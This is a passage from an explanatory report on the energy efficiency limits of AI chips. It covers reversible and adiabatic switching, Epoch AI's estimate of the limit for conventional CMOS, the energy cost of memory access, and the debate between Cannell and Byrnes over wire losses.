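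Now suppose that the supply voltage rises steadily over a time t, much longer than RC, where R is the resistance. The current is about Q/t, and a current I through a resistance R releases heat at a rate of I²R. Over the whole ramp, the heat is

(Q/t)² × R × t = RC²V²/t.

Charging with a voltage ramp of duration t loses 2RC/t times as much energy as charging abruptly. A ramp lasting 100 RC loses 2 per cent as much, and doubling its length halves the loss. The supply can recover the stored energy by ramping back down.

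Raising a switch's energy barrier to make it more reliable reduces the minimum energy it must lose. Frank points out that a bit loses its signal energy to noise only when the noise causes an error, so the unavoidable average loss from errors is (kT ln r)/r. With r = 10¹⁷, this is about 4×10⁻¹⁶ kT.

The method works only if the ramp starts at the voltage already on the wire. If a circuit connects a wire holding a 1 to a supply at 0 volts, the charge rushes out and the full ½CV² becomes heat. To choose the right ramp, the circuit needs another copy of the bit or the inputs to recompute it. Reversible logic keeps those inputs and can recover the wire's energy as it uncomputes the result, whereas ordinary logic has often overwritten them and then loses the energy as heat.

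Leakage limits how slow the ramps can usefully be. A slower ramp wastes less in resistance but gives the transistors more time to leak, and the total is smallest when the two losses are equal. Frank and Edwards modeled this balance using the roadmap's projections. Their results for a gate with its load, at the end of the roadmap unless stated, are:

| Way of switching | Energy lost per switch (aJ) | Multiple of kT at 300 K |
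|---|---|---|
| Conventional, standard voltage, 2022 | about 490 | 118,000 |
| Conventional, standard voltage | 240 | 58,000 |
| Conventional, 0.245 volts | 40 | 9,700 |
| Conventional, voltage chosen for highest throughput | 9.8 | 2,400 |
| Adiabatic, standard voltage | 0.76 | 180 |
| Adiabatic, 0.245 volts | 0.099 | 24 |

Frank and Edwards report a gain of about 400 times when comparing adiabatic with conventional switching at 0.245 volts. Against conventional circuits at their best voltage, the gain is about 100 times. Both figures are for chips that draw only 0.01 watts per die, whereas a single H100 can draw 700 watts. The advantage grows at low power because an adiabatic gate loses less energy per switch as it slows, while a conventional gate loses the same energy at any speed. With a hundredth of the power, a conventional gate runs at a hundredth of its speed, but an adiabatic gate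 can still run at a tenth, until leakage becomes the main loss.

The best result also depends on channels with only about 27 kT of energy, well below Frank's own 40 kT standard. At 27 kT, the chance of an error is about one in 5×10¹¹. Frank and Edwards say the voltage this result requires may not be achievable. Their model also leaves out gate leakage and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. The 0.76 aJ figure at standard voltage is a safer guide to what the method might deliver, though it also excludes these losses.

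### Speed, area and clock circuits

A chip that switches more slowly does less work per second, but AI computations split easily among many processors, so adding chips can make up for the lost speed. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that running more reversible chips at a lower speed still saves energy overall. In the ideal case, ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work with a tenth of the resistive loss. However, the buyer pays for ten times as much silicon, so the design makes economic sense only when electricity and cooling are expensive compared with chips.

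The power supply is a harder problem. It has to deliver smooth voltage ramps to every gate and take the energy back each cycle, so it also acts as the chip's clock. Sandia designed a resonator for this, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between coils and capacitors. In simulation it recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the signal energy, but the simulation used a simple model of the chip. On a real chip, the load changes with the data from cycle to cycle, and the wires that distribute the ramps also lose energy. Frank lists both problems, along with the overhead of reversible algorithms and the lack of design software.

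### Measurements from reversible chips

The energy savings measured so far are much smaller than the simulated ones. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, has a resonator and simple reversible logic on one piece of silicon. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation when the company tested it in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, states that the resonator cut energy use by a factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, compared with a conventional driver, with data moving at 500 megahertz. A factor of 1.41 is a saving of 29 per cent, which agrees with the Science News figure.

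Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that simulations had predicted a saving of 50 per cent. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and left the logic unoptimized. The chip also uses a 22-nanometer process, several generations behind current AI chips. It demonstrates that a resonator on the chip can recover more energy than it wastes, but a saving of 30 per cent on an adder is far from a factor of 100 on a processor.

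Sandia National Laboratories' test chip is a 720-stage shift register, a chain of circuits that pass bits along, made in a much older 180-nanometer process. Sandia says it is still testing the chip and gives no measured energy figure. Its figure of 2 attojoules (aJ) per transistor per cycle, compared with more than 10,000 aJ for conventional switching, comes from simulations of a 350-nanometer process.

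Vaire's website lists press articles about its work up to September 2026, but none of the titles announces measurements from a second chip. The company plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank said that the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems. He estimated that the field had received only tens of millions of dollars in research funding over several decades.

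## The limit for conventional chips with real wires

Reversible chips have saved little energy so far, and nearly every chip in use discards its signal energy each time it switches. The efficiency limit for these conventional chips depends on their wires as well as their transistors, because sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), written for Epoch AI, models both and estimates that conventional chips could reach about 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/J in FP4, which the paper translates into a 207-fold improvement on the H100.

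The estimate applies to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and do not recover their signal energy. It excludes reversible computing, analog circuits, optical links, computing inside the memory, and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes. Any of these might beat the limit, so it is not a fundamental physical limit.

### Energy for switches and wires

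The model adds the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the heat from one transistor switch, and N_T is the number of switches per FLOP. C_L is the capacitance of a wire per meter, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V is the supply voltage. The second term is the energy CV² lost in charging and discharging each wire, multiplied by N.

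| Parameter | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch, Q_S | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ joules |
| Switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter | 6.3×10⁻¹¹ farads per meter |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | 49 nanometers |
| Wires charged per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.245 volts |

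The range for Q_S, 7 to 240 kT, comes from earlier estimates, including Frank's, for switches that discard their energy. Its geometric midpoint of 42 kT is close to the barrier that gives an error rate of 10⁻¹⁷. The low end is too optimistic for ordinary logic, because at 7 kT about one switch in 1,400 would go wrong.

Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. They counted 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 because designers can often save a few, and assumed that a tenth of them switch in any one operation, which gives 30 switches. The upper figure of 3,000 comes from assuming that all 300 switch and adding a tenfold overhead for control circuits. Such an overhead seems realistic judging by the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of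 them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about 49,000, ten times the 4,800 that Ho and colleagues estimate for a bare 16-bit multiplier.

Wire capacitance has stayed near 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter since at least 2007, because shrinking a chip's features barely changes it. Better insulation could reduce it by a factor of about four at most, but the model allows for a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues estimated wire length by calculating how much wire each active transistor in an H100 would have to charge for the chip to use 700 watts. The result was about 240 nanometers, or five times the spacing between transistor gates. They applied the same ratio to a spacing of 38 nanometers, which the industry roadmap projects for 2037, and to one of 2.5 nanometers, which assumes gates about as narrow as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal. They also assumed that each switch charges one wire, so N has the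 same range as N_T.

With every parameter at its midpoint, the switches use 5.2×10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and the wires use 5.5×10⁻¹⁷. The total is 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 9×10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly picked each parameter at random from its range, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about half the midpoint figure. It is lower because high energy use in either the switches or the wires raises the total a lot, while low energy use in one of them can reduce the total by no more than that component's share.

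The paper contains a small error in the range for wires alone. It gives 1.5×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but the parameters in the table give 2.4×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁹. The upper limit was probably meant to be 1.3×10¹⁹, since the paper's discussion of leakage puts the best case for wires at about 10¹⁹. The error need not affect the final estimate, which comes from sampling the parameters directly.

The simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times in their online summary.

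### From FP4 to the H100

The H100 does not support FP4, so Ho and colleagues converted their FP4 limit to FP16 for the comparison. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by ordinary long multiplication takes about n² small steps, so they assumed that energy grows with the square of the precision. Going from 4 bits to 16 therefore raises the energy 16-fold and lowers the limit to 2.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 reaches 1.4×10¹² FLOP/J in FP16, so the limit is about 207 times higher.

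The same calculation for the B200 gives a gap of about 130 in FP16 and about 520 in FP4. Rubin's gaps are about 170 in FP16 and 310 in FP4. The B200's gap is larger in FP4 because the chip does only four times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16, whereas the model assumes 16 times as many.

Quadratic scaling works fairly well for multipliers. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) explains that the number of gates grows with the square of the length of the significand, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits. In the 7-nanometer figures it cites, a multiplication uses 1,310 fJ in 32-bit format and 210 fJ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. This is about a sixfold reduction, compared with the fourfold reduction predicted by squaring the total number of bits.

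Addition keeps narrower inputs from saving as much energy as quadratic scaling predicts. A chip usually adds its products into a running total of 16 or 32 bits, however short the inputs are, and Lemieux and Overton note that addition now uses more resources than multiplication in narrow formats. *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) compares designs in which the circuits that keep the running total take up 39 to 66 per cent of the arithmetic unit's area. Switching the inputs from FP8 to FP4 lowers the power from 64.5 to 38.3 milliwatts, a factor of 1.7, whereas quadratic scaling predicts a factor of 4.

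*TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated an arithmetic unit that adds products into a 32-bit total. The unit uses 1.80 pJ per FLOP in FP16, 0.84 in FP8 and 0.41 in FP4, so going from FP16 to FP4 cuts the energy 4.4-fold, close to the B200's saving. It reuses the same circuits for every format. A unit built only for FP4 might save more, but commercial AI chips also have to support several formats.

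The 207-fold figure is therefore uncertain. If energy per operation falls only fourfold between FP16 and FP4, a limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/J in FP4 implies a gap of about 840 for the H100 in FP16. The FP4 limit itself could also be wrong, because the count of switches starts from a bare multiplier with no wide adder. Comparing chips with the limit directly in FP4 avoids the conversion, but the resulting gap of 520 for the B200 is probably too large because of the missing adder.

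### Low voltages and small switches

The model's midpoint voltage of 0.245 volts is about a third of today's 0.7 volts. Because wire energy scales with the square of the voltage, this reduction alone cuts wire energy by a factor of about eight.

In theory, transistors can switch at as little as 0.036 volts. But at that voltage, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and Ho and colleagues judged that the necessary error correction would cancel the savings. At their lower bound of 0.1 volts, the calculated ratio of on to off current is about 46. In earlier work they cite, a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that its transistors leaked more energy than the lower voltage saved. According to another source they cite, practical chips need 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive enough current.

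If 0.5 volts is the practical minimum, wires at the midpoint capacitance and length use 2.3×10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, and the midpoint limit falls from 9×10¹⁵ to 3.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is well within the model's stated uncertainty. The more optimistic results, above 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, generally require low voltages along with short wires or few switches. They also require low leakage, but the model doesn't account for leakage. Ho and colleagues calculated that leakage would be negligible in the best transistors, but only if the voltage stays high enough.

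The switches themselves would also have to use much less energy. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of today's most advanced transistors uses 30 to 50 aJ per switch, about 200 times the model's midpoint of 0.17 aJ. At 0.245 volts, a 0.17 aJ switch moves only about four electrons. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ. Using that figure instead of the midpoint lowers the limit to about 5.6×10¹⁵ FLOP/J, still close to the simulation's result.

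### The energy of moving data

The model's most generous assumption is that the wires inside an arithmetic unit are typical of all the wires a FLOP needs. A chip must also fetch numbers from memory, over distances of millimeters or centimeters instead of nanometers. The 240-nanometer figure for the H100 includes some of the energy for this, because it is based on attributing the chip's entire 700 watts to wires. But the model then shrinks all the wires in proportion to the transistors, even though smaller transistors don't bring the memory closer.

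Ho and colleagues estimate that reading DRAM, a computer's main memory, currently takes about 5 pJ per bit, and that an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 pJ. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes more energy than 500 operations. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor. Estimates for recent versions range from 3.44 to 6.7 pJ per bit. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ for HBM3e, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models 6.2 to 6.7 pJ for its successor, HBM4.

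The energy of memory access has fallen more slowly than the energy of arithmetic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold between the 45-nanometer and 7-nanometer generations of chips, while a 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM stayed at about 1,300 pJ. HBM4 at full speed may use no less energy per bit than HBM3e, depending on its voltage. *RPU* proposes a redesigned HBM that would use 1.45 pJ per bit but would lose most of its capacity.

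Chips spread the energy of reading a number over many FLOPs by reusing it. At 5 pJ per bit, reading a 4-bit number takes 20 pJ, as much energy as about 180 FLOPs at the B200's FP4 rating or about 94,000 FLOPs at Epoch AI's limit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes only 4,096 FLOPs per input number, so reading every input just once would add 4.9 fJ per FLOP, 23 times the model's total of 0.21 fJ. The chip would then reach about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/J, only 22 times the B200's FP4 efficiency.

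Using larger matrices or keeping intermediate results on the chip would reduce the memory energy per operation. Writing text for a single user increases it, because the chip then uses each of the model's weights for only one multiplication and one addition per token. In that case, reading a 4-bit weight adds 10 pJ per FLOP, about 90 times the B200's rated energy per FLOP. A chip could approach Epoch AI's limit only if memory also became far more efficient, or if the work needed very little data from outside the chip.

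### Cannell's limit on wires

In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that wires leave conventional chips much less room to improve. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometer long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1-electronvolt electron. Each tile must pass the bit on reliably, which takes about 1 electronvolt. A wire therefore uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer, or 100 fJ per bit per millimeter. Running at 0.1 volts with complex error correction might reduce this to 10 fJ.

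Charging a wire takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometer, so 10⁻¹⁵ joules can charge 200 wires that are each 50 nanometers long. Cannell thinks 10⁻¹⁵ joules is close to the practical minimum for a low-precision FLOP. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that 2021 GPUs were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limit, probably closer to one. Light can carry bits over long distances more efficiently than wires can, but Cannell considers optical components too large to replace the short wires that dominate a chip.

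Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, disputes the tile argument in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. When a transistor changes the voltage on a short wire, the voltage rises or falls along the whole wire together. The wire's parts never hold separate bits, so no bit is copied or erased from one nanometer to the next. The energy is lost in charging the wire's capacitance and depends on the square of the voltage.

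Byrnes estimates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Chips use several hundred millivolts because their transistors need it. Lowering the voltage to what the wire needs could therefore cut the energy lost in it by nearly six orders of magnitude. This would require billions of tiny voltage converters, or switches that work at about a millivolt. Byrnes thinks several such designs are physically sound but doubts they will reach commercial chips soon, though some have been demonstrated in laboratories. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* makes the more general point that moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

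Cannell replied to Byrnes that "fundamental" had been a regrettable word, and that the limit describes a tradeoff between energy, size and speed. Larger wires or electromagnetic waves can carry a bit with less energy but take up more space, and carbon nanotubes might get down to 10⁻²² joules per nanometer but would be slower. As evidence for the tradeoff, Cannell noted that nerve fibers and copper wires use similar amounts of energy for their size, although evolution and engineers produced them independently. Cannell also accepted the other critic's point that claims about thermodynamic limits should specify conventional computers.

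The critics are right about the physics, but Cannell's figure describes present-day wires well. A capacitance of 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter at 0.7 volts gives a CV² of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometer, without relying on tiles. Wires in memory chips use more energy because they run at a higher voltage, about 1.1 volts. The formula gives 0.24 pJ per bit per millimeter for them, and *RPU* estimates 0.2. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's model, a wire would use about 4×10⁻²¹ joules per nanometer, roughly 26 times less than Cannell's figure.

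The two estimates for a whole FLOP are closer than the argument suggests. Cannell's 10⁻¹⁵ joules corresponds to 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, which is about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate and just within one standard deviation of it. Even by Cannell's figure, the B200 in FP4 uses about 110 times the minimum energy per FLOP.

### How long the improvement could last

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024, for Epoch AI) measured the trend in FP16. At 40 per cent a year, a 207-fold improvement would take ln 207 / ln 1.4, or about 16 years. The H100 was released in 2022, so conventional chips would reach the limit around 2038.

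Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still gives efficiency growth of 40 per cent a year, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures don't match, since growth of 40 per cent a year doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years. Doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29 per cent a year, which would lengthen the 16 years to 21.

Recent chips fit the slower rate better. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) found that FP16 energy per operation fell by 31 per cent a year, equivalent to a 45 per cent annual gain in FLOP/J, but much of that gain came early. Efficiency rose 11-fold between the P100 of 2016 and the A100 of 2020, helped by the introduction of tensor cores. It rose only 2.9-fold between the A100 and the B200 of 2024, a gain of about 31 per cent a year, and Rubin's FP16 rating is worse than the B200's. For whole AI supercomputers,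 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a gain of 34 per cent a year. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about 18 years. Progress may also slow as chips approach the limit, so 2038 is better read as an early date than as a forecast.

Ho and colleagues also used their limit to estimate the largest possible training run, the computation that produces an AI model. The world used about 5×10²⁰ joules of primary energy in 2021. Spending all of it on one year-long run at 2.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/J would allow about 1.5×10³⁵ FLOPs in FP16, which they round to 10³⁵. That is roughly ten billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. At the H100's efficiency, the same energy would allow about 7×10³². Chips and electricity would probably become too expensive long before a run reached either size. Hardware is the larger expense for now. Ho and colleagues calculate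 that an H100 priced at $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years.
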